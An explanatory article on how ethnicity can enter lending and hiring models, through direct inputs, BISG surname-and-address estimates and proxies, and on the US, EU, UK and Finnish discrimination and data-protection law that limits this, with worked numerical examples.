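# Using ethnicity as a predictive feature in lending and hiring models: legal limits, accuracy gains and fairness trade-offs

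## What it means for a model to use ethnicity

Lenders and employers use statistical models to predict whether a borrower will repay or a new employee will do the job well. Such a model turns facts about an applicant into a number that helps decide who gets the loan or job and what interest rate a borrower pays. Ethnicity, which here includes both race and ethnic origin, is a protected attribute in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, meaning that the law forbids lenders and employers to base certain decisions on it. It also correlates with some of the outcomes they want to predict and with much of the information they already hold. A model can therefore "use ethnicity" in several senses, including one in which nobody records the applicant's ethnicity.

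### From past cases to a decision

A lender builds a predictive model from loans it has already made. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 from a large US online lending platform. The records include the information that went into the platform's model when each borrower applied, and the borrower's later monthly repayments. Each piece of information about the borrower is a feature. Typical features include income and past missed payments, and online lenders' models often use thousands. The target is the outcome to predict, which here is default, or failure to repay. Software then searches for the formula that best links the features to the target across all the past loans. The researchers used XGBoost, a popular program that adds up the results of many small decision trees.

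Suppose someone now applies for $10,000. The lender puts her features into the formula, which predicts, say, an 8% probability of default. Many lenders refuse anyone above a cut-off, such as 15%. For applicants below it, the prediction also affects the interest rate. If defaulters repay nothing, a lender that wants to earn 5% on one-year loans has to charge people with an 8% risk about 14.1% interest, because the 92 borrowers in every 100 who repay must also cover the losses on the other eight. For people with a 4% risk, the rate is about 9.4%. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied automated both approval and pricing. It aimed for a higher return on riskier loans, so its interest rates rose faster with risk than in this example.

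A hiring model has the same parts as a lending model. A call-centre company might have records of 2,000 people it has hired. The features could be a typing-test score and the number of months in the last job, and the target a "good" rating from a supervisor after one year. The model gives a new applicant a 0.62 probability of a good rating, and the company interviews everyone above 0.5. Because the target is a supervisor's opinion, a model that predicts ratings perfectly will still reproduce any unfairness in how supervisors rated one group. A missed payment is more objective than a rating, but neither the lender nor the employer finds out how the people it turned away would have done.

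AUC (short for "area under the curve"), a common measure of a model's quality in this field, is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. If two people defaulted, with predicted risks of 30% and 12%, and three repaid, with predicted risks of 20%, 8% and 5%, there are six possible pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter. The defaulter at 30% outranks all three non-defaulters and the one at 12% outranks two, so the model orders five of the six pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. Real credit models can be much closer to guessing than newcomers expect. When Coots and colleagues rebuilt their platform's model without ethnicity or gender, it had an AUC of 0.665.

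AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. If a lender halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, but the prices would be badly wrong. Pricing therefore also requires calibration, which means that among people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% default. A model can be calibrated overall but not within each group. Suppose 100 borrowers each have a predicted risk of 10%, and ten of them default. If six of the 80 borrowers in group A default (7.5%) and four of the 20 in group B do (20%), the model overestimates the risk for A and underestimates it for B. A lender that uses it to set prices will overcharge A and undercharge B relative to their risk.

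### Five ways for ethnicity to enter

The most direct way for a model to use ethnicity is to take it as an input when making a decision, alongside features such as income and payment history. A model that does this is called aware, and one that doesn't receive ethnicity is called blind. Coots and colleagues built one of each to compare them, and they note that a US lender could not legally use the aware one.

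A blind model may still contain a proxy, a feature that predicts the target at least partly because it correlates with ethnicity. For example, if most people in a district belong to an ethnic group that defaults more often, their postcode will help to predict default even if living there does not make anyone more likely to default. The postcode may also help for other reasons, such as the recent closure of the district's main employer. One way to separate the two effects is to compare people of the same ethnicity across districts, because any predictive power the postcode keeps in that comparison does not come from ethnicity.

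A lender can also leave ethnicity out of a model's inputs and use it only while building or testing the model. If two such models predict default equally well, the lender might test both on data that include ethnicity and choose the one that refuses fewer Black applicants. Ethnicity then affects which model the lender uses.

Lenders and employers can use ethnicity after the prediction is made by applying separate score scales or cut-offs to different groups. For example, an employer might give everyone the same test but set the pass mark at 65 points for one group and 70 for everyone else. Adding five points to that group's scores and using a pass mark of 70 for everyone would have the same effect.

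Ethnicity can also be a condition of eligibility to apply. The main example is the special purpose credit programme, which US statute allows, under conditions, to reserve credit for a group with unmet needs. A non-profit lender might offer small loans only to members of an economically disadvantaged ethnic group, then assess applicants with an ordinary blind model. *§ 1002.8 Special purpose credit programs*, a current rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that writes the federal fair-lending regulation, can still allow this. But it now bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex as a condition of eligibility in programmes they design themselves.

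Two legal wrongs are relevant across these five uses. Disparate treatment, called direct discrimination in EU and UK law, means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. A lender commits it by charging an applicant more because she is Black, whether a loan officer or a formula sets the price. Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in EU and UK law, occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than others and the lender or employer cannot adequately justify it. The CFPB removed disparate impact from its lending regulation with effect from 21 July 2026, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether the courts will agree (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

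### How lenders and employers know a person's ethnicity

All of these uses except the proxy require someone to know or estimate each person's ethnicity. This is hard, partly because ethnicity is easy to confuse with related attributes. For example, a woman whose ethnicity is Indian might have British nationality (citizenship), Kenya as her country of birth and Gujarati as her mother tongue. Her national origin would also be Indian, if that means the country her family came from. A model might include any of these attributes, and each would reveal something about her ethnicity without being the same thing.

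The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars US lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour or national origin, but allows them to ask about permanent residency and immigration status. The categories are partly a convention. The US census treats Hispanic as an ethnicity and Black or white as races, but the statistics that lenders and regulators use to estimate race and ethnicity often merge the two questions, so a person who reports being both Hispanic and Black counts only as Hispanic.

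Self-reports are the most reliable source of data on ethnicity, but US lenders may not ask for them on most consumer loans, including car loans and personal loans. Mortgages are the large exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires the lenders it covers to collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. Applicants may decline to answer, so a substantial share of mortgage records lack this information (Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor, 2025, in *STRATA*). Small-business lending will become another exception on 1 January 2028, when lenders must start collecting the required data, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. The CFPB's rules also let any lender ask about race for a "self-test" of its compliance if it tells applicants why it is asking and that they need not answer.

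US employers have more data on ethnicity, at least for their current employees. Most private employers with 100 or more staff file an annual report, the EEO-1, on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workforce, and they collect the data by inviting employees to identify themselves. They may collect less in future, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which receives the reports, voted 2–1 on 21 July 2026 to propose abolishing them, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Moves to End Demographic Reporting* (2026). The proposal has no effect until the agency completes its rulemaking, and Morgan Lewis, in *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026), advised employers to keep offering self-identification in the meantime.

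### Estimating ethnicity from a surname and an address

Analysts often estimate ethnicity where they may not ask about it. The personal-loan platform in the study by Coots and colleagues had no record of its borrowers' ethnicity, so it used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's likely ethnicity from surname and address. The CFPB adopted the same method for its checks on lenders and described it in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

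BISG starts from the surname. The US Census Bureau publishes tables showing how people with each surname described their race and Hispanic origin, for every surname shared by at least 100 people. Some surnames are almost enough on their own to predict race or ethnicity. In the 2020 census, 91% of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic (Census Bureau, *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States*, 2026), and in the 2010 census, almost 98% of people named Yoder were white (Census Bureau, *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity*, 2017). Smith is much less informative, since about 73% of Smiths were white and 22% Black in the 2000 figures that the CFPB used.

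The address then adjusts the surname figure through Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Write p(r | s) for the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and q(g | r) for the share of group r who live in area g. The probability that a person with that surname in that area belongs to group r is

P(r | s, g) = p(r | s) × q(g | r) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups.

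The CFPB's worked example is a person named Smith who lives in California. (In practice the area is usually a census block group, a unit of a few streets, but a whole state keeps the arithmetic short.)

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | BISG estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
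| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

The products add up to 8.06%, so the estimated chance that this Smith is Black is 1.34 divided by 8.06, or 16.6%. This is down from 22% because Black Americans are less likely than Americans overall to live in California. The estimated chance that this Smith is Hispanic has more than tripled because Hispanic Americans are more likely to live there.

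The calculation assumes that, among people of the same ethnicity, surname has no bearing on where they live. In the CFPB's example, this assumption would fail if Black people named Jones favoured a certain neighbourhood more than other Black people and other Joneses did. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a proposed improvement by Greengard and Gelman, who replace the assumption with counts of surnames by place from state voter files.

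The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications whose applicants had reported their ethnicity. The AUC for identifying Black applicants was 0.95, meaning that 95% of the time, a random Black applicant had a higher estimated probability of being Black than a random non-Black applicant. The AUC was similarly high for Hispanic, white and Asian applicants, but only 0.68 for American Indian and multiracial applicants.

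BISG can have a high AUC and still misclassify many individuals. In the CFPB's data, 4,777 of the 11,871 Black applicants (40%) had an estimated probability of being Black below 50%, so a rule that assigned people to a group only above 50% would have missed them. The estimates were also imperfectly calibrated. Of the 1,680 applicants with an estimate between 50% and 60%, only 44% had reported that they were Black. The CFPB says this is probably because BISG draws on the whole population, while mortgage applicants are disproportionately white. The errors are also systematic. Chalavadi and colleagues, who work for a company with a competing method, cite evidence that BISG often classifies minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as white, which can make a lender's approval gap look smaller than it is.

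## Laws against ethnicity as a direct input

A lender in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom cannot lawfully set prices using a model that includes ethnicity, even if including it makes predictions of default more accurate. Accuracy would improve if, for example, the lender knew every applicant's ethnicity without error and its records showed that one ethnic group defaulted more often than another among people with the same income and payment history.

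Suppose two applicants for a one-year loan match on every feature except ethnicity, and a model that uses ethnicity predicts an 8% risk of default for the first and 10% for the second. A lender that wants to earn 5% and recovers nothing from defaults will charge them about 14.1% and 16.7%. The second applicant pays more because of her ethnicity, and this difference in treatment makes her price unlawful even if both rates are exactly right for the applicants' groups.

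### The American statutes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) applies to loans of every kind. The 1974 Act banned discrimination only by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age in 1976. The Act forbids creditors to discriminate on these grounds "with respect to any aspect of a credit transaction", as quoted in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The ban therefore covers the interest rate and the credit limit as well as the decision to lend.

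Regulation B, which implements ECOA, provides in § 1002.6 that a creditor "shall not consider race, color, religion, national origin, or sex" in any aspect of a credit transaction unless another law permits or requires it. A lender that feeds ethnicity into its model breaks this rule even if no applicant can show that it harmed her. ECOA does let lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as the system doesn't count age against people aged 62 or over. Congress thus let lenders use one protected attribute, age, because it predicts default, but made no similar exception for race.

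The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in July 2026 but left the ban on disparate treatment in place. Some supporters of the change told the CFPB that this ban already protects borrowers, including from a lender that deliberately uses a proxy. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to reverse the CFPB's changes. Using race as an input to an ordinary credit model will remain unlawful whichever side wins.

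Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, which forbids them to discriminate in making home loans available, or in the terms of those loans, "because of race, color, religion, sex, handicap, familial status, or national origin".

The main statute for employers is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which applies to those with 15 or more employees. It forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". In 1991 Congress added that a claimant need only show that race was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors also played a part. An employer whose model has 500 features therefore can't defend itself by arguing that ethnicity contributed very little. If the employer proves that it would have rejected the applicant anyway, the court can't award her damages or the job, but it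 can still declare the practice unlawful and order the employer to stop. The 1991 law also banned employers from adjusting test scores by race.

The oldest of these laws is section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866. It gives everyone the same right "to make and enforce contracts" as white citizens. Loans and jobs both involve contracts, so it applies to lenders and employers of any size, and it sets no cap on damages. The Supreme Court reads "race" in this statute to include ancestry and ethnic characteristics, and in *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987) it let a professor of Arab ancestry sue under it. However, section 1981 covers only intentional discrimination, and since *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) claimants have had to show that the outcome would have been different but for their race. This is unusually easy to check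 for a model that uses ethnicity as an input, because the model can be run again with only the applicant's recorded ethnicity changed.

### True generalisations and the Manhart case

The leading American decision on the use of accurate group statistics concerns sex discrimination. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Department made its female employees pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than men on the same salary, because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, even though nobody in the case disputed the difference in lifespan and the Department had not acted out of prejudice.

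Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, began with Title VII's protection of "any individual". Many women die younger than the average man, and these women had taken home less pay to fund long retirements they would never have. The Department replied that it had to use the average because it could not know in advance which women would die early. Stevens answered that even a true generalisation about a group does not justify treating a person worse when it may not apply to her. The Department failed the Court's test because it would have treated the same employee differently if she had been a man.

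The Department also argued that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would subsidise women's pensions. Stevens replied that insurance always makes low risks pay for high ones. Healthy employees, for instance, subsidise the medical care of ill ones without anyone calling it discrimination. He added that Title VII contains no defence for an employer who shows only that one group costs more.

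Stevens also pointed out in the opinion that actuaries could find differences in life expectancy between races, and he thought it unreasonable to suppose that Congress had meant to let employers pay people less on that basis. The ruling on sex thus rests partly on the assumption that the same practice would be unlawful for race.

Chief Justice Burger, joined by Justice Rehnquist, dissented on this point. He argued that the Department really cared about longevity and had no reliable information about it except sex. His argument has some force, because every prediction from limited data treats a person as a member of some group. Even two borrowers with the same income and payment history can differ in how likely they are to repay. The majority's reasoning can't forbid all generalising, and is more convincing as a limit on which generalisations employers may make. Congress named a few attributes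 and barred their use, whatever they predict. *Manhart* interprets only Title VII, but ECOA likewise protects "any applicant", and courts often look to Title VII when they interpret it. A lender would also have a weaker excuse than the Department, because an applicant's income and debts predict her repayment much better than anything a pension fund knew could predict how long its members would live.

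Title VII's one defence for openly hiring by a protected attribute applies where religion, sex or national origin is a "bona fide occupational qualification" that the business reasonably needs to operate. Congress deliberately left out race and colour, and the House of Representatives voted down an amendment in 1964 that would have added them. With such an exception, employers could have argued that their white customers preferred white staff. In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled against an Indiana nursing home that had honoured a resident's request for no Black nursing assistants.

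The defence remains available for national origin, which overlaps with ethnicity, but it would not help an employer using a predictive model. In *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), an age discrimination case, the Supreme Court required an employer to show either that nearly everyone in the excluded group was unable to do the job safely or that it had no practical way to assess people individually. Evidence from a model that a group's average job rating is a few points lower would not prove either point.

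### Direct discrimination in the EU and the UK

The EU's Race Equality Directive (2000/43) covers recruitment and services offered to the public, such as loans. To decide whether direct discrimination has occurred, courts compare the victim's treatment with that of a real or hypothetical person in a comparable situation. An employer or lender may justify indirect discrimination by showing that it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means, but the directive contains no such general justification for direct discrimination.

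EU law allows two exceptions to its ban on ethnic discrimination. Member states may permit measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages, and they may let an employer require a characteristic related to ethnicity where the job genuinely depends on it. A theatre might rely on the second exception to cast an actor for a particular role. That exception makes EU law more permissive than Title VII, but a correlation between ethnicity and performance would not qualify, since the job doesn't depend on the worker's ethnicity.

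The UK's Equality Act 2010 forbids treating someone less favourably "because of a protected characteristic", and it defines race to include colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. A good motive is not a defence. In the *JFS* case (2009), a Jewish school in London gave priority to children whose mothers were Jewish by descent or by a conversion that the school recognised. The school saw this as a religious rule, but a majority of the Supreme Court held that it discriminated directly on the basis of ethnic origin. Lady Hale wrote that however justifiable such a policy might be, "the law admits of no defence". *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) quotes this passage to correct a common assumption that direct discrimination is hard to commit with an algorithm or easy to excuse.

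British law makes exceptions for some other attributes. Financial firms may use age to price risk because it is related to health and the ability to repay. Until 2012, insurers throughout the EU could also set premiums by sex if they had actuarial data to support the difference. The EU's Court of Justice ended that exception in *Test-Achats* (2011), a ruling similar to *Manhart*. The Race Equality Directive never contained a similar exception for insurers.

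Unlike Regulation B, the Equality Act does not forbid a lender to consider a protected attribute, only to treat someone worse because of it. Sargeant and Magnusson therefore suggest that a model using ethnicity might be lawful if ethnicity made it more accurate without leading to less favourable treatment, though they note that no official guidance covers the point. Few models seem likely to meet that condition. If ethnicity affects the predictions at all, one applicant will score worse than an otherwise identical applicant of another ethnicity, and the Act protects every ethnic group. The lender could avoid less favourable treatment only if the difference in scores never changed a decision or a price, and then it would gain nothing from including ethnicity.

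### Data protection rules on ethnic data

European lenders and employers also face a separate obstacle in data protection law. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Lenders normally justify their use of personal data by saying that they need it for a contract or have a legitimate interest in it, and neither ground is on the list. Explicit consent is, but the applicant must give it freely, which is hard to claim when she needs the loan or the job. (The EU permits some use of ethnic data to test systems for bias, under separate conditions.)

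Article 22 also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Such decisions may rely on ethnic data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the rule can apply to a credit-scoring agency even when the bank makes the final decision.

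The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from using the GDPR's special categories of data, including ethnic origin, to assess creditworthiness for consumer loans, even if the applicant consents. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general rules on automated decisions but kept a stricter rule for decisions that use special categories of data.

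### Points for mother tongue in Finland

A Finnish case shows how these principles apply to a real credit model. In July 2015, a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online with credit from the finance company Svea Ekonomi. He spoke Finnish and lived in a rural area. The company refused him. When he asked why, it first said it did not have to give a reason, then said the decision came from a credit score, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*.

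Svea had found nothing against him in its own records or the national register of payment defaults, so only the score, supplied by an outside company, counted against him. The scoring system awarded points to population groups according to the share of each group with a poor credit record. Men got fewer points than women because they default more often. Native Finnish speakers got fewer than native Swedish speakers, and age and place of residence also affected the total. Svea never checked the man's income or financial position, and its application form did not ask about them. A practical reason for this, according to Sargeant and Magnusson, is that the credit was tied to a single online purchase, which left little room for detailed checks.

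Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal issued decision 216/2017, which the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) dates to 21 March 2018. The most damaging fact was that the applicant would have had enough points for Svea to give him the credit if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his mother tongue. *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, records that the tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds at once. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, which Svea would have to pay only if it failed to change its policy within six months.

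Finnish-speakers are the large majority in Finland, where only about 5% of people have Swedish as their mother tongue. The case therefore shows that discrimination law can protect majorities as well as minorities. Sargeant and Magnusson report that the system also put members of ethnic minorities with other mother tongues at a disadvantage.

Svea argued that it had an acceptable objective and used proportionate means. The Finnish Act allows this defence more widely than British law does, including for direct race discrimination. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman explains that, under the Act, different treatment is direct discrimination only if it lacks an acceptable aim or reasonable and proportionate means. The tribunal agreed that making a profit and assessing creditworthiness were legitimate aims, but it rejected the means. In its view, assessing creditworthiness requires looking at a person's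 own credit history, income and assets, and a lender may not decide solely on the basis of other people's behaviour.

The tribunal gave a different reason for each attribute. It found that using mother tongue would in practice lead to "segregation on ethnic lines" without a compelling justification. On residence, Svea had offered no evidence that general data about an area proved anything about one resident's ability to repay. Age might be acceptable for young people with little credit history, but not in the way Svea had used it. The tribunal rejected sex because EU law already banned its use as an actuarial factor. Sargeant and Magnusson infer from this that sex should not be part of the true model of default, but that confuses whether sex predicts default with whether a lender may use it. Men in Finland did default more often, even though lenders could not legally act on the difference.

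Svea's country manager, Pasi Väre, told the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset that the company was being singled out, since lenders very generally used similar models, and that its decisions rested on an overall assessment of each applicant. He also insisted that the company must be free to decide whom it lends to and that no outside body could set its criteria. The ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, agreed with him on one point, saying that as far as her office knew, other creditors also used such scores without assessing each applicant's solvency (Equinet). Svea announced an appeal but never filed one, so the decision is final and no higher court has reviewed its reasoning.

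The ruling leaves some doubt about whether a lender may use a model that combines protected attributes with income and debts. Pimiä told MTV Uutiset that asking for an applicant's sex was not a problem in itself, but that a credit decision should not rest mainly on protected attributes. AlgorithmWatch also reads the ruling as allowing statistical scores as long as they are not the sole basis for a decision. A lender would be unwise to rely on this, because an applicant who falls below the cut-off due to a three-point difference for mother tongue can make the same counterfactual argument as the man in the Svea case, however many other features the model has.

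Eight years later, some Finnish lenders had still not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law. The *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) by FIN-FSA, the country's financial supervisor, reports this finding from its 2025 review of providers of unsecured consumer credit. It relied on the lenders' own answers and does not say how many had failed to make the assessment. All the lenders reviewed now use the Positive Credit Register, a national database of people's incomes and loans. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman (2021) had hoped that the register would reduce the use of discriminatory criteria, and it makes a failure like Svea's to look at income harder to excuse.

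### Country of birth, nationality and language

The Finnish Act lists language as a separate protected attribute, so the tribunal could rule on the use of mother tongue without deciding whether Finnish-speakers are an ethnic group. Elsewhere, a lender might argue that language, nationality or country of birth differs from ethnicity, and whether that argument succeeds depends on the jurisdiction.

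The main EU case on this question is *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15), which the Court of Justice decided in April 2017. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, applied with his Danish-born partner for a loan to buy a car. Both sent copies of their driving licences, which showed their places of birth. The lender then asked only Huskic for a copy of his passport or residence permit, because its anti-money-laundering procedures required extra proof of identity from people born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association.

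The Court held that this was neither direct nor indirect discrimination by ethnic origin. It reasoned that ethnicity depends on a combination of factors, such as language, religion, culture and traditions. Country of birth may be one of them, but it does not determine ethnicity by itself, and people born in one country do not all share an ethnicity. The Court also found no indirect discrimination because the rule applied to everyone born outside the listed countries and did not single out a particular ethnic group. Oddly, this means that a lender's rule may avoid a finding of indirect discrimination because it burdens many ethnic minorities at once. The case concerned only an extra identity check, so a court might be stricter with a model that charged people more for being born in Bosnia, although country of birth alone would still not count as ethnic origin under the Court's definition.

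An American lender would lose the same argument. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court defined "national origin" as the country where a person was born or from which their ancestors came. The official commentary on Regulation B accordingly bars lenders from refusing credit because an applicant comes from a particular country. In the UK, the Equality Act's reference to national origins also makes country of birth a legally risky feature.

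US law treats citizenship differently from ethnicity. A clothing manufacturer in San Antonio refused to hire Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen, because it employed only US citizens. More than 96% of its employees there were of Mexican ancestry, and the Supreme Court concluded that the company had not discriminated by national origin. US employers and lenders still can't use citizenship freely, because federal immigration law restricts its use in hiring and many courts apply section 1981 to discrimination against non-citizens. Regulation B does let a lender consider immigration status, which may affect the lender's ability to recover the debt.

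The Race Equality Directive expressly excludes differences of treatment by nationality. Other EU rules partly fill this gap. The new Consumer Credit Directive bans lenders from discriminating by nationality against people who live legally in the EU, though it lets them offer different conditions where objective criteria justify them. In an older Hungarian case, a Polish citizen who had lived and worked in Hungary for years, and spoke excellent Hungarian, could not buy a mobile phone on credit because the lender wanted a Hungarian identity card. The Hungarian equality authority, EBH (2017), recorded the complaint under "other status", and the parties settled. In the UK, nationality is part of the legal definition of race, so a lender that used it as a feature would normally commit direct discrimination. The definition does not cover immigration status, as the Supreme Court held in *Taiwo v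 Olaigbe* (2016).

The legal risk of using language in a model depends largely on whether the model uses mother tongue or ability. A call centre that serves French customers can test applicants' French, and someone who learned it at school can pass. A model that gives points for having French as a mother tongue would score her lower even if she spoke it perfectly. American and British courts recognise that language is connected to ethnicity, though they don't treat the two as identical. In *Dziedziak v Future Electronics* (2012), a British appeal tribunal upheld a finding of race discrimination where a manager had told a Polish employee not to speak "her own language" at work.

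### An estimated ethnicity as an input

A lender that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity could estimate it with BISG and use the resulting probability in its model. The model might, for example, add three percentage points of default risk multiplied by an applicant's estimated probability of being Black. The Smith in California, with a probability of 16.6%, would then get about half a point of extra risk, and someone with a probability of 90% would get 2.7 points. Because nobody recorded anyone's race, the lender might say that it used only a name and an address.

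That defence would very probably fail in the United States. BISG exists only to estimate race and ethnicity, so a lender that includes its output in a model is considering race, which Regulation B forbids. A federal appeals court has already recognised that names often serve as a proxy for ethnicity. It held in *El-Hakem v. BJY* (2005) that a manager's insistence on calling an Arab employee "Manny" instead of Mamdouh could be race discrimination under section 1981.

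Errors in the estimates would not give the lender a defence either. If the Smith in California is white, he still pays more because the model assigns him some probability of being Black. Finnish law explicitly bans discrimination based on an assumption about a person as well as on a fact. HelpAge, a charity network for older people, notes that this includes an inaccurate perception that someone belongs to a protected group. In the UK, the Equality Act also covers such cases, because it forbids less favourable treatment because of "a" protected characteristic and does not require the victim to have it. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice let a Bulgarian shopkeeper who was not Roma complain of a practice directed at a mainly Roma district.

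At least one European case has dealt with names in a financial algorithm. Sweden's Equality Ombudsman brought a case against the money-transfer company Western Union, which blocked payments by people whose names matched those on EU sanctions lists. The matching was so crude that it caught many men of Arab or Muslim background, according to Equinet's *Algorithmic Discrimination in Swedish Financial Service Providers*. Western Union was not trying to estimate anyone's ethnicity, so a lender that uses BISG scores to do so is easier to challenge.

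The estimate would also be ethnic data under the GDPR. In a 2022 Lithuanian case (C-184/20), the Court of Justice held that Article 9 covers information that reveals a sensitive attribute indirectly, as the name of someone's partner may reveal their sexual orientation. A surname might fall outside this rule when a lender uses it only to address a letter, but that seems very unlikely once the lender uses it to estimate the probability that the applicant belongs to an ethnic group.

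## Features that stand in for ethnicity

A lender that leaves ethnicity out of its model, and never estimates it from names and addresses, can still charge people partly by ethnicity. The remaining features contain some of the same information, and a model trained to predict default will use that information if it improves the prediction. The size of this effect varies between models, and a researcher who knows the borrowers' ethnicity can measure it.

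### What makes a feature a proxy

A feature is a proxy for ethnicity if it predicts the target, such as loan default, because of its correlation with ethnicity. Among people who match on the model's other features, ethnicity must help to predict default, and the feature must be more common in one ethnic group than in another. Uneven distribution across ethnic groups is not enough on its own. Whether a feature is a proxy also depends on what else the model contains. A postcode may be a proxy in a model whose only other feature is income, but stop being one once the lender adds savings, if low savings were the reason that one group defaulted more often.

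People use the word "proxy" for three different situations. In the first, someone deliberately chooses a feature to stand in for ethnicity. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) cites the old appraisal maps of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, a US agency, which gave the lowest rating to areas with even a small Black population. A lender that refused loans in those areas could turn away Black applicants without asking anyone's race. A deliberate proxy like this need not predict default.

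A pure proxy predicts default only because it correlates with ethnicity. For example, a model trained on shopping records might score customers of a Caribbean grocer as riskier, even though they repay just as often as other borrowers of the same ethnicity.

Most ordinary credit features predict default within every ethnic group and are also correlated with ethnicity. For example, someone who has missed payments is more likely to default than someone of the same ethnicity who hasn't, and Black Americans have more missed payments on their records on average. Such a feature may be partly a proxy for ethnicity, in which case the model gives it the wrong weight, or it may not be a proxy at all.

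### How a blind model shifts the effect of ethnicity

*Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) mentions frequent changes of address as a feature that may help to predict default without a clear business reason, and that may also stand in for race. Suppose a lender has made 10,000 loans, 8,000 to people in group A and 2,000 to people in group B, and knows which borrowers had recently moved house. Moving adds two percentage points to the risk of default in both groups. Belonging to group B adds four points, for reasons the lender can't observe, such as having no relatives who could help with a payment.

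| Borrowers | Number | Share who defaulted | Prediction of a blind model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, stayed | 7,200 | 5% | 5.4% |
| Group A, moved | 800 | 7% | 9.4% |
| Group B, stayed | 800 | 9% | 5.4% |
| Group B, moved | 1,200 | 11% | 9.4% |

A regression on both variables recovers the two effects exactly. If the lender drops ethnicity, the regression can only compare the 2,000 people who moved, of whom 188 defaulted (9.4%), with the 8,000 who stayed, of whom 432 did (5.4%). Moving now seems to add four points instead of two. Statisticians call the difference omitted-variable bias, and with two variables it follows a simple formula:

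weight in the blind model = weight within groups + effect of ethnicity × (group B's share of those with the feature − its share of those without it)

Moving adds two points within each group, and belonging to group B adds four. Group B makes up 60% of the movers and 10% of the stayers, so a model that omits ethnicity gives moving a weight of 2 + 4 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 4. If moving had no effect within either group, the model would still give it a weight of two, purely as a proxy for ethnicity. The weight would also be two if ethnicity had no effect of its own, however strongly it was correlated with moving. Omitting ethnicity can also shrink a weight, when the two terms in the sum have opposite signs.

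The blind model overestimates risk most for the members of group A who moved. They share a feature with group B but not its higher default rate, so they pay for a 9.4% risk when theirs is 7%. Group B still has a lower average predicted risk than it would under a model that included ethnicity. The gap between the two groups' average predicted risk falls from five points to two, but only one of those two points comes from the real effect of moving. A lender with data on ethnicity could remove the other point by estimating the weights with ethnicity included and then averaging it out before scoring applicants.

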